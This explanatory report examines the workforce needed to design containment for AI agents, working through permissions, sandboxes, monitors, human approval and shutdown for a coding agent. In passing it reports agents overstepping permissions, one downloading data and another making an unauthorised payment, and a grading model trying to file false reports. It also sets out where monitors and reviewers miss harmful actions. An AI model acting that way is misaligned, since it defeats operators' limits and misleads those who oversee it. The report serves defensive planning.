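# The shortage of people who can design AI agent containment, and how fast their number can grow

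## What containment work is and what counts as a shortage

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. A chatbot's user can choose not to follow bad advice, but an agent with access to email and a payment account can send messages and spend money before anyone checks what it is doing. Containment is the set of technical limits on what an agent can access and do, together with the means to monitor and stop it.

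Companies that build agents and businesses that run them inside their own systems need people who can design containment. Governments and auditors need people who understand containment well enough to judge it. The job is new, and how quickly the number of people who can do it could grow depends on labour markets and training as much as on the technology.

### Agents, limits and the people responsible for them

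In joint guidance released on 1 May 2026, Australia's national cyber security centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a model joined to tools, outside data, memory and planning software (CISA, 2026). Some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a job. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions, and the agencies warn that organisations often grant too many. Their example is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. A containment design typically combines that rule with a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), monitors that check the agent's actions and raise alerts, and a way to stop the agent.

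*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, calls the failure of these arrangements a "control incident". It defines this as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The document uses the term "super intelligence agent" throughout, but its definition would fit a fairly ordinary model with tools. An outsider tricking an agent into misbehaving does not count as the primary cause of a control incident, because someone instructed the action and the cause has to be the agent itself.

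Security staff have long experience of keeping intruders out, but an agent is already inside, with permissions that its operator gave it. ASD's ACSC and its partners nonetheless advise organisations to handle AI security within established cyber security rather than as a separate discipline. If that is right, the people who could do containment work are mostly existing security engineers who need some extra training, and there are a lot of them. But the same agencies warn of immature standards, gaps in the available tools, and agents that behave differently when someone is testing them, and a conventional security career does not prepare a person especially well for any of these. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, has separate entries for AI security, technical safety research, and governance and policy. Existing security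 skills probably transfer easily to some of the work and not to the rest, so a single figure for "AI security people" can hide important differences in what those people are able to do.

Four kinds of worker share the job. Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. An engineer builds the limits and monitors, so that the agent can reach the refund system but not payroll, its actions go into a log it cannot edit, and a staff member can cut it off. A researcher then tests whether the limits hold and whether the monitors detect misbehavior. NIST, NSA and CISA want these tests done before anyone relies on the controls, and they treat checking the monitors as a separate practice, since a monitor that misses misbehavior gives false assurance.

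A governance specialist sets the rules and assigns responsibility. In the shop, that means deciding how large a refund can be before a person must approve it, who answers for a wrong one, and who must be told after an incident. Little of this involves writing code, but a specialist who does not know what the monitors can detect will write rules that nobody can enforce. An independent auditor checks the whole arrangement from outside the company. Auditors need enough technical skill to find what the company's staff missed and the independence to report it.

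One person can do several of these jobs, particularly in a small firm. The jobs are poor substitutes for one another, though, so a company with ten governance specialists and no engineer has rules but no containment.

### Why demand rose in 2026

Part of the demand followed public failures. In July, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI afterwards set up a page disclosing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under the company's new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment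 from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit false reports of what it had found.

Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI typically learned of them, or disclosed them, months later. Of the four it added in October, all from June, it had discovered three only in August or September. This delay is better evidence about staffing than the incidents themselves, because an overstep in June that goes unnoticed until September points to too little monitoring, or too few people able to make sense of it, as well as a problem with the agent's limits. According to Forlini, OpenAI responded by strengthening its security controls, blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its grading, and extending monitoring to all evaluation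 traffic and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for results). All of these measures require people's work, and wider monitoring in particular produces more alerts to investigate every week for as long as the models run.

Governments added to the pressure with the October practices, which ask companies to work with outside auditors and evaluators. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called them the most detailed US federal guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. The practices are voluntary, so they give companies a reason to look for auditors but don't require them to find any.

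The incidents don't account for the whole rise. By 21 March, months before the Hugging Face hack, the chief AI officer of SANS Institute, a security training company, had found more than 2,500 open advertisements for AI and machine-learning security engineers, a category that barely existed three years earlier. Employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of cyber security adverts in the G7 countries between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*. This is a loose test, because AI skills can mean using AI to do ordinary security work. Regulation was also adding to demand. In SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report*, 95% of organisations reported that regulatory directives affected their hiring, up from 40% in 2025.

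So the incidents added urgency to a rise that was already under way, and the published figures do not separate the two. In October, *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reported that businesses were seeking hundreds of specialists to protect their models, agents and other AI applications. That same month, executives at security vendors and resellers said in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) that businesses could no longer rely on an AI provider's built-in safeguards. These executives sell the alternative, but they also conceded that the disclosed cases may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test frontier cyber models. That is a fair reason to expect the effect on hiring to be strongest at the AI companies themselves.

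### Three meanings of "shortage"

Whether hundreds of open posts amount to a shortage depends on the definition, and economists use more than one. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a lasting situation in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions. If employers want *Q<sub>D</sub>* workers at the prevailing wage and *Q<sub>S</sub>* people will take the work, the shortage is *Q<sub>D</sub>* − *Q<sub>S</sub>* unfilled posts.

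In the second meaning, used in early studies by Kenneth Arrow and William Capron and by David Blank and George Stigler, a shortage occurs when demand grows faster than supply can follow. The sign of this is pay rising faster than in occupations with similar requirements, which Barnow and colleagues looked for in published data. In the third meaning, which Arrow and Capron called a "social demand shortage", the market produces fewer workers than society would like, even if every employer is content. For containment, that means too few people to keep agents safe.

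An invented example shows how far these can differ. A country employs 100 containment engineers at $200,000 each, and every post is filled, but keeping the agents in use there acceptably safe would take 300. After a serious incident, frightened companies want 150 engineers, but they have already fixed the year's salaries, and only 110 people will work at that rate. A year later they raise pay to $260,000, while pay in comparable software jobs stays flat. The higher pay attracts more people, some companies drop their plans because of the cost, and employment settles at 130 engineers.

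| | Engineers wanted at going pay | Engineers available at that pay | Unfilled posts | Rise in relative pay | Short of the 300 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| One year after | 150 | 110 | 40 | 0% | 190 |
| Two years after | 130 | 130 | 0 | 30% | 170 |

Someone who counts vacancies finds a shortage only in the middle row. Someone who tracks pay finds it only in the last, by which time the vacancies have gone. The gap in safety is there throughout, and it is largest before the incident, when the market looks perfectly calm. (It can go the other way too. If containment turned out to be easy, companies could bid against each other for more engineers than safety requires.)

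The market can settle so far below the safe number because a company does not bear all the harm its agents do. When an agent takes data from a government website, some of the harm falls on whoever runs the website, and the AI company does not account for it in its hiring budget. Barnow and colleagues mainly considered a different cause, governments setting pay too low, but the result is similar. Under this meaning of shortage, market data cannot show that the safe number is 300. People who agree on every fact about hiring can still disagree about that number because they disagree about how dangerous agents are.

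The other two meanings are easier to measure, though not easy. Some posts are always empty while people change jobs, and Barnow and colleagues found no precise line between a shortage and a tight market. Official US statistics were too broad to help much, because they put all computer programmers in a single occupation while employers wanted people with particular skills. Barnow and colleagues relied instead on signs such as rising pay, wider recruiting, and employers training their own staff. They looked at home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers, occupations in which they or the press had seen signs of shortage, and found no current shortage in any of the four. The very weak economy at the time probably explains much of that, but the result is still a reason not to take employers' complaints at face value.

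Similar caution applies to AI security. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* gives an average salary of about $185,000 for AI security engineers. That is high, but it isn't evidence of a shortage without last year's figure and the trend in comparable jobs. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at SANS, argued in the trade magazine Intelligent CISO that organisations already have people, but that they are too busy with daily operations to learn new skills. SANS sells training, so this conclusion suits its business. The claim can still be tested, because if Lee is right, freeing existing staff to learn should relieve the shortage faster than advertising for new ones.

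### Stock, flow and three speeds

The pool is the stock of people who could do containment work now, whether or not they are employed in it. Each year some people enter the pool and others leave it:

*next year's pool = this year's pool + entrants − leavers*

If 60 people join a pool of 200 and 20 leave, the pool grows by 20%, to 240. If 60 leave, it does not grow, however good the entrants' training was.

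Hiring figures often don't separate growth in one employer's containment team from growth in the pool of people who can do the work. When an AI company recruits an engineer from an auditor, its containment team grows by one, the auditor's shrinks by one, and the pool stays the same. Rapid growth at a single employer is therefore weak evidence that the pool can grow rapidly. Moving an engineer into a safety post from elsewhere in the same company always adds to the number of people doing the work, but it adds to the pool only if the engineer could not have done the work before. Two people who each spend half their week on containment count as two people in the pool but one full-time equivalent.

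Three speeds determine how fast an organisation or a country can respond to a shortage. One is time to hire, which runs from opening a post to filling it. This can be long even when suitable people exist. In the SANS Institute survey, 55% of senior security hires took six months or more. Faster hiring fills posts sooner, but by itself it does not create new experts.

Time to train is how long a newcomer takes to become useful, which depends on what they already know. A security engineer learning about agents presumably needs less time than a recent graduate. Barnow and colleagues treat physicians as the extreme case, because their training takes so many years that supply cannot rise quickly however obvious the demand. They also noticed that several occupations had raised their entry requirements, or were considering it, despite persistently tight labour markets. US pharmacists, for example,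 had recently begun to need a doctorate. Formal licences for AI auditors could likewise make auditors better but slow the growth in their number.

The time it takes before someone can supervise others gets the least attention but may matter most, because newcomers to a young field learn largely from people who already do the work. In an invented example, 20 experienced people can each train two newcomers a year, and nobody leaves. If newcomers can supervise as soon as their year of training ends, the field trains 40 people in the first year, 120 in the second, 360 in the third and 1,080 in the fourth, for a total of 1,600. If they need three more years of practice first, the same 20 supervisors train 40 people in each of the four years, for a total of 160. In practice, a lack of money or good applicants would stop the faster version well before 1,600, but it could fall far short of that and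 still train many more people than the slower one.

Conventional security careers may be producing fewer future supervisors. SANS Institute found that staff cuts most often affected security analysts, threat intelligence analysts and incident responders, traditionally entry routes into the profession, while organisations struggled most to fill expert and senior posts. Employers can recruit senior staff from one another, but the profession's total supply of them depends on how many people held junior posts some years earlier.

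## Containing one coding agent: the design and the skills it takes

How long it takes to train someone in containment depends on what the job demands, and working through one design shows much of that. Suppose a company has an agent that reads its code, edits it and deploys it, releasing the new version to customers. The company can tolerate clumsy edits because its engineers can correct them. But it wants to completely prevent the agent from deploying a change that no person has approved.

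### Seven states and the moves between them

One way to build that rule into software is a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the only moves allowed between them. This one has seven states. In Idle the agent has no task. In Plan it works out what to do next, and in Read it fetches files. In Edit it changes a copy of the code and tests it inside a sandbox. In Await approval it can do nothing while a person examines the finished change. In Deploy, release software sends the approved version to customers. In Halted the agent has no permissions until a person restarts it.

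| From | To | Condition for the move |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Plan | An authorised person assigns a task |
| Plan | Read | The requested files fall within the task |
| Read | Plan | The files have arrived |
| Plan | Edit | The plan names the files to change |
| Plan | Idle | The task needs no change to the code |
| Edit | Plan | A test fails, or the agent needs more information |
| Edit | Await approval | All tests pass, and the software locks the change |
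| Await approval | Edit | The reviewer asks for changes |
| Await approval | Deploy | The reviewer approves this exact version |
| Deploy | Idle | The release finishes |
| Any state except Halted | Halted | A person or a monitor stops the agent |
| Halted | Idle | A person investigates and restarts the agent |

With seven states, there are 42 possible moves from one state to another, and the table permits 17. The AI model can only request a move. The controller, a separate piece of ordinary software, tracks the current state and refuses any move that is not in the table. The model therefore cannot deploy a change directly from Edit, even if it reasons that the change is too urgent for review.

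### Checking every path

The agent can move between Plan, Read and Edit any number of times, so there are infinitely many possible paths and nobody can check them one by one. But the number of states is finite, so we can instead remove Await approval, along with every move into or out of it, and check which states the agent can still reach from Idle. It can reach Plan and Halted, and from Plan it can reach Read and Edit. Read and Edit lead only to Plan or Halted, and Halted leads only to Idle, so the agent can't reach Deploy. Every path to Deploy must therefore pass through Await approval, and the only move from there to Deploy requires the reviewer's consent.

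*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. It extracts the graph of states and moves from workflows built in four common agent frameworks, deletes the steps where a person reviews the work, and searches for any remaining route to a sensitive tool. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and graphs of 5,000 states took less than a second. If a route exists, the tool prints it. For example, if a developer added a move from Edit to Deploy for emergency fixes, the tool would print Idle → Plan → Edit → Deploy. Ordinary testing would find the mistake only if a test happened to take that route. Of the 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues built to test the tool, 55% failed a rule requiring human review. Because the workflows were built for that purpose, the figure doesn't show how often companies make this mistake.

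Someone still has to choose the right thing to check, which is harder than it looks. Suppose the developer instead adds a retry that lets the agent go from Deploy straight back into Deploy after a failed release. The deletion test still passes, because the agent can't reach Deploy the first time once Await approval is removed. But the retry might deploy newer code that nobody has approved.

To catch this, the search must also track whether the current release has approval. The reviewer's consent sets approval to yes, and leaving Deploy sets it back to no. This gives 14 combinations of state and approval. Starting from Idle without approval, the original design can reach seven of them: Deploy with approval, and the other six states without it. When the developer adds the retry, Deploy without approval is also reachable, so the check fails as it should. Xavier and colleagues use the same method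 for rules about the order of events.

This proof is about the table, which only describes the running system. It assumes that Deploy covers every way code can reach customers. Fred Schneider made the same point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) about a rule against sending messages. A program may have many ways to send one, some of them obscure, and the designer has to find them all before the rule blocks everything it appears to block. For this part of the job, thorough experience of the company's release systems probably matters more than skill in logic.

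The proof also doesn't cover what happens inside each state. The agent can write faulty code that passes every test, and a tired reviewer can approve it, without breaking the rule. If other software changes the graph while the agent is running, someone has to run the check again. The proof doesn't show that the agent will get anything done, since an agent that stays in Plan forever satisfies the rule against deploying without approval.

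### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

The controller is a simple case of what Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called execution monitoring. Such a monitor checks each step a program is about to take and stops the program if the step would break a rule. Its decisions can depend on the program's earlier steps, but not on its future steps or on what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider found that a rule must meet three conditions for such a monitor to be able to enforce it.

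The rule must judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it to other possible runs. Write *p*(*σ*) for "run *σ* is acceptable". The other two conditions are then:

*if not p(τ), then not p(τσ), for every continuation σ*

*if not p(σ), then not p(σ[..i]), for some finite number of steps i*

In the first line, *τ* is a partial run, and *τσ* is the same run continued. If a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation of it is unacceptable too. The monitor needs this condition because the program might stop at any moment, so it can't let an unacceptable run continue in the hope that later steps will fix it. In the second line, *σ*[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of the run. Every unacceptable run must become recognisably unacceptable after some finite number of steps, because otherwise the monitor would never know when to act.

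Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. They all have the form "this never happens", as in "the agent never deploys without approval". The rule "every approved change eventually reaches customers" is not a safety property, because however long a change has waited, it could still go out tomorrow. A company that wants this rule has to enforce it another way, such as by having staff chase stalled releases. Confidentiality is not a safety property either, because whether an outsider could infer customer data from the agent's output depends on what the output would have been with different data, and the monitor has access only to the run that happened. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no outgoing messages after the agent has read a customer record.

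Some "never" rules are out of reach too. "No change ever waits more than an hour for a reviewer" has the right form, but a monitor that stops the agent does not stop the clock. (The result concerns monitors that watch and stop. Software that can also insert actions or hold them back can enforce somewhat more.)

Schneider's analysis implies that several monitors, each enforcing one rule, will together enforce all the rules, so different people on a containment team can write different rules. It also implies that stopping the agent more often never breaks a safety property, so an agent left permanently in Halted obeys every one. A useless agent can therefore have a perfect enforcement record, and someone has to measure usefulness separately. The monitor must also see every relevant step, be protected from changes by the program it watches, and be able to stop that program. The logic doesn't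 guarantee these conditions, so the sandbox, the logging and the shutdown mechanism have to provide them.

### Current tools for enforcing rules on agents

Engineers now have tools that apply this theory to AI agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For the coding agent, a request to deploy would trigger the rule, which would check whether the change lacks approval and, if so, stop the deployment. In tests, the rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. A simulated household robot stopped carrying out hazardous instructions, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results show how well such rules handle dangers the designer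 has already thought of.

Checking actions one at a time can miss violations that consist of several harmless-looking steps. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving software in which an agent estimates how the camera moved and then uses the estimate without validating it. The paper's monitor judges each new action against the whole history. It found 95.8% of the violations in 152 labelled runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It can only check what the agent does through its tools, not a calculation inside a script, which is one reason a company can't rely on a monitor without a sandbox.

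*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design above. The agent writes its plan as a set of states and conditional moves. Before the agent uses any tool, a program called a verifier rejects any plan that could break a rule. A monitor then checks each action, because the agent may depart from its plan. There were no violations across 207 tasks and four AI models, while the best alternative complied 93% of the time.

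Soteria also completed more tasks than the alternatives, even though blocking unsafe actions can reduce task completion. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, describe an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They call this loss the "verifier tax". The evidence for it comes from a single study, and Soteria's results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable if a blocked agent has an approved alternative.

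These methods are only beginning to reach ordinary products. Most defences shipped with agents are still simple lists of rules, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), although *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that Amazon has added support for rules about the order of events.

The scarce skill in all of this seems to be writing the rules. In Soteria an AI model drafted them, and the researchers then went through the written policy clause by clause to see what it had missed. Dantas and colleagues identify this step as the bottleneck for the whole field. On one benchmark, 96% of the formal descriptions that GPT-4o wrote were grammatically valid but only 25% had the intended meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models presumably do much better. Still, a wrong rule is worse than an obviously broken one, because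 every later check will pass and the company will believe it has protection. (The survey gives most of the field's main findings its lowest rating for certainty, so the exact figures may not last.)

### The components and the occupations behind them

The transition table is one part of a containment design. The other parts need different knowledge, and people in established occupations already have nearly all of it.

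| Component | What the designer has to get right | Established occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Transition rules | Stating each rule exactly and checking every path | Formal methods |
| Permissions | The least access that each state needs | Access control, with formal methods for critical policies |
| Sandbox | Limits that hold for every program the agent starts | Operating-system security |
| Logging | Complete records that the agent cannot change | Incident response |
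| Monitor | Few missed actions and few false alarms, measured on realistic cases | Machine learning evaluation |
| Human review | What people see, and how often they have to decide | Incident response for alerts, software engineering for code |
| Shutdown | A safe condition to stop in, and a way back to it | Functional safety |

Permissions can follow the states. In Read the agent can open only the files its task requires, and in Edit it can write only to its own copy of the code. Only the release software holds the credential for releasing code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises companies to start an agent with few or no credentials and issue short-lived ones for each task. Access-control engineers do similar work for human staff, whose duties change much less often than an agent's tasks. Formal methods can help too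 where a mistake would do serious harm. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed Cedar, its language for writing permissions, so that engineers could prove security properties of the software that applies them, as Brooker and Desai describe in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*.

Setting up the sandbox requires someone who understands operating systems. A coding agent runs programs that start other programs, and a control inside the agent's own software may miss these. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because it covers every process, however that process started. NVIDIA treats three limits as mandatory: no network connections except to known destinations, no writing outside the agent's workspace, and no changes by the agent to its own configuration files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance,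 because each new capability needs configuring.

Good logs let an investigator reconstruct what the agent saw, what it asked to do, what the controller allowed and who approved which version. Incident responders know from experience what useless logs leave out, so it makes sense to have them specify what the log should record. AWS's PObserve tool compares logs from running systems with the behaviour their formal design permits. Comparing the coding agent's log with the transition table in the same way would reveal any deployment that had no approval before it.

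### The monitor, and how many people its alerts require

The controller checks only whether an action is permitted, so a monitor, usually another AI model, has to judge whether it is sensible. The monitor's error rates largely determine how many people the company needs.

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9 of the 10, and it will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless actions. In general:

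*alerts = detection rate × harmful actions + false alarm rate × harmless actions*

This comes to about 1,009 alerts a day. At five minutes each, they take 84 hours to review, which is a day's work for 12 reviewers working seven hours each. If a better design cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, there are about 109 alerts, which take nine hours and need fewer than two reviewers. To cover seven days a week with reviewers who each work five, the company has to employ 17 people with the first design and 2 with the better one, so a designer who makes this improvement reduces the number of reviewers needed by 15.

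Raising the detection rate barely changes the workload, since even perfect detection would add only one alert a day. Nearly all the work comes from harmless actions because there are so many of them.

Real monitors show that lower false alarms can come at a price. The technical blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's test results for auto mode, a monitor that decides whether its coding agent, Claude Code, may take an action without asking the user. The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. With a further stage the rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of harmful actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic's monitor blocks actions rather than sending each one to a reviewer, so putting its rates into the example is only an illustration:

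| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts a day | Hours of review | Reviewers | Harmful actions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1,009 | 84 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 109 | 9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 8.5% (Anthropic, first stage) | 93.4% | 8,508 | 709 | 101 | 0.7 |
| 0.4% (Anthropic, full monitor) | 83% | 408 | 34 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The full monitor needs about 96 fewer reviewers and lets through roughly one more harmful action a day. A company can't tell from the error rates alone whether this is a good trade, because it depends on what the harmful actions are.

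The error rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions when other testers gave it deliberately ambiguous tasks. The company therefore needs people trained in machine learning evaluation to work on the monitor. They have to build test cases that resemble what the company's own agents do, and then notice when the agents' work has changed so much that the old results no longer apply.

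OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring can produce very few alerts. Its monitor examined tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to AINews. That is about seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests, and one person could spend an hour on each. LLMBase reports that OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident response teams investigate the alerts, so people in an established occupation already do part of this work. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about cases that employees also missed. OpenAI took months to discover some of the incidents it later disclosed.

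### Human review and shutdown

The approval rule depends on the reviewer checking each request carefully. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which testers were shown a dangerous command presented as a routine request. According to the developer site Hyrax, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped it, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

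Anthropic has an interest in showing that its monitor beats manual review, and testers may be less careful than engineers who are affected by the result. Even so, the gap between the monitor and manual review is large. If reviewers at the coding agent's approval step did no better than the testers, about 86 of every 100 dangerous changes would go through without breaking the approval rule.

False alarms probably make this worse. In the example with 12 reviewers, each handles 84 alerts a day and on most days sees no more than one real problem. The staffing arithmetic is based on the assumption that they recognise it. Cutting false alarms would save reviewers time and probably also help them stop more harmful actions.

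People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they at least show that users read the plans. Under the design above, the reviewer makes one decision on each finished change, whereas many coding tools require approval for every command. The designer needs the skill to choose what the reviewer sees at that point and to keep such decisions rare enough that people still think about them. NVIDIA similarly wants exceptions to the sandbox's limits to be infrequent, with a fresh approval for each one.

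Shutdown is easy in Read or Edit, where the controller only has to move the agent to Halted. It is harder in Deploy, because half of the company's servers may be running the new version and half the old one, and stopping then could do more damage than letting the release finish. The designer has to decide in advance whether to complete the release or return every server to the previous version, and then test that the chosen procedure works. *From Models to Systems* (Xue, 2026) describes the general problem as what to do when step six fails after the first five have already taken effect.

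Functional safety engineers, who design the protective systems of machinery and vehicles, deal with this routinely. Much of their work is finding a condition in which the equipment can safely stop. Schneider noted that safety-critical systems mostly need "never" rules, and he saw no obstacle to using his monitors there. The way of thinking is similar for AI agents, though a functional safety engineer might still need retraining to work on them.

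### How much each specialist would have to learn

A company could staff this design work with people from existing occupations, but each group would have gaps, which Xue lists in a keynote to a security conference. Security specialists understand threats, privileges and containment, but often overlook that an agent's repeated reasoning can produce behavior nobody planned. Machine learning specialists are good at shaping and measuring behavior, but tend to overlook authority and recovery from failure. Conventional software engineers know how to test and maintain programs, but not programs that respond differently to the same request. This is one experienced person's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with *Every layer counts* (2026), in which the software vendor Red Hat observes that at many companies the people who build agents are rarely the ones who secure them.

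Practitioners disagree about how much machine learning a security engineer needs to know. In InfoQ's *Virtual panel* on AI security, the consultant Vijay Dilwale argued that engineers don't need to be experts in it. He said they need to know how these systems fail in practice, which they learn by experimenting on them. Igor Maljkovic, a researcher at the University of Genoa, considered a deep understanding of AI and its mathematics essential. For the coding agent, Dilwale seems right about most of the components. An engineer can keep the release credential away from a language model without knowing how the model works internally. Maljkovic has a stronger case on the monitor, where the designer must judge why a model misses things and whether a test result will hold up. If so, a security engineer could take on most of this design after fairly modest retraining, but people who can design the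 monitor would still be hard to find.

Engineers at AWS learned a formal method from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, although formal methods have a reputation for being the slowest part to learn. The method was TLA+, a mathematical language for describing and checking designs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that these engineers ranged from new recruits to the most senior, that some of them learned it on evenings and weekends, and that AWS had used it on ten large systems.

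Brooker and Desai, writing a decade later, report that many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ as AWS extended the methods beyond the first teams. The most likely explanation is that the early learners, who studied the language at weekends, were unusually keen. If so, two to three weeks is a fair estimate for volunteers but too optimistic for other engineers.

In response, AWS has been developing P since 2019. Engineers use this language to describe a system as a set of state machines that communicate with one another, which is how many AWS developers already thought about their work. Teams behind some of the company's largest storage, database and computing services now use P. The coding agent's transition table is a similar kind of design, so an engineer who can write P would find little new in it. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to make such descriptions easier to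 write, but they still name the steep learning curve as a main barrier. They attribute part of it to universities, which rarely teach even basic formal reasoning.

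## Job adverts and headcounts: what they say about the pool

Nobody keeps a register of people who can design containment, so any estimate of their number has to start from records kept for other purposes. Job adverts show which combinations of skills employers want, and headcounts of AI safety organisations show how many people already do related work. Neither covers people who could design containment but do other work, and the design of the coding agent suggests there are quite a few of them.

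### Which skills employers want

80,000 Hours runs a job board for roles that it thinks could do a lot of good. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board carried 3,654 adverts for AI safety and security roles at 540 organisations. 80,000 Hours tags each advert with the main skills required, usually one to three. Research was the most common tag, on 43% of adverts, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%) and information security (19%).

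Employers differ greatly, which the averages do not show. Six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) placed 645 of the adverts, and Anthropic alone placed 253.

| Skill wanted | AI companies (645 adverts) | All other employers (3,009 adverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 48.7% | 12.3% |
| Software engineering | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| Research | 37.1% | 44.3% |
| Security and software engineering together | 20.0% | 3.4% |
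| Security and research together | 8.1% | 4.7% |

AI companies were about four times as likely as other employers to want security skills, and about six times as likely to want them together with software engineering. Public bodies mostly wanted policy and research skills, though more than half of their 386 adverts came from the UK AI Security Institute. Charities and other non-governmental organisations wanted research, policy and outreach skills. Among the other employers, universities wanted security skills most often, in about a fifth of their adverts.

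The 48.7% is better treated as an upper limit on demand for containment. AI companies also need security engineers to stop outsiders stealing their models, and those engineers get the same tag as the ones who build sandboxes for agents.

The data have other weaknesses. Companies fill many posts without advertising them, particularly senior ones. One advert can cover several posts, and an employer may advertise the same post twice. The tags record only the main skills, so a job tagged "research" may still involve a fair amount of programming. The adverts stop in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face hack, so they don't show any change in hiring that followed it.

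Adverts are also a poor guide to how many people a company already has, because they show the roles it is trying to fill, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, cautions in its study of AI companies' vacancies. Twenty open posts could belong to a large, growing team or to one that barely exists yet.

### Why two skills shrink the pool

A job that needs two skills can be much harder to fill than a job that needs only one of them. Suppose a country has 100,000 software engineers, of whom 5% (5,000 people) can secure a computer system and 4% (4,000 people) can measure how well a machine learning model performs. A company looking for only one of these skills has thousands of candidates.

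Suppose first that the skills are independent, so that a security engineer is as likely as anyone else to know how to evaluate a model. Then 4% of the 5,000 security engineers can also do evaluation, so requiring both skills cuts the pool to 200 people.

In reality the skills are probably correlated, because people choose their training and their jobs. If *p* and *q* are the shares of engineers with each skill, and *r* is the correlation between them, then:

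*share with both skills = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))*

| Correlation (*r*) | Engineers with both skills |
|---|---|
| −0.04 | 29 |
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 627 |
| 0.3 | 1,481 |

The result is very sensitive to *r*. A weak correlation of 0.1 triples the number of candidates, and a slightly negative one nearly eliminates them. So someone could know exactly how many security engineers and machine learning evaluators there are and still be badly wrong about how many people are both.

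People with security skills are presumably more likely than others to have software engineering skills, since many security engineers write code for a living. The pool for the AI companies' most common pairing is therefore larger than you would get by multiplying the shares of people who have each skill. Security and machine learning evaluation, the pair needed for a good monitor, are less likely to occur together. Xue's keynote described security and machine learning specialists as having nearly opposite blind spots, which suggests a correlation close to zero or even negative.

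AI companies may have adapted to the shortage of people with both security and research skills. If the tags on their adverts were independent of each other, about 123 of the 645 adverts would combine security with software engineering, and 129 do. About 116 would combine security with research, but only 52 do. The companies may know how few people have both skills and divide the work between two posts, or most of their security work may involve no research. Either way, an employer can often hire two people instead of finding one with both skills, provided it can pay both and one of them understands enough of the other's work to notice when the parts don't fit.

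### How many people work in AI safety

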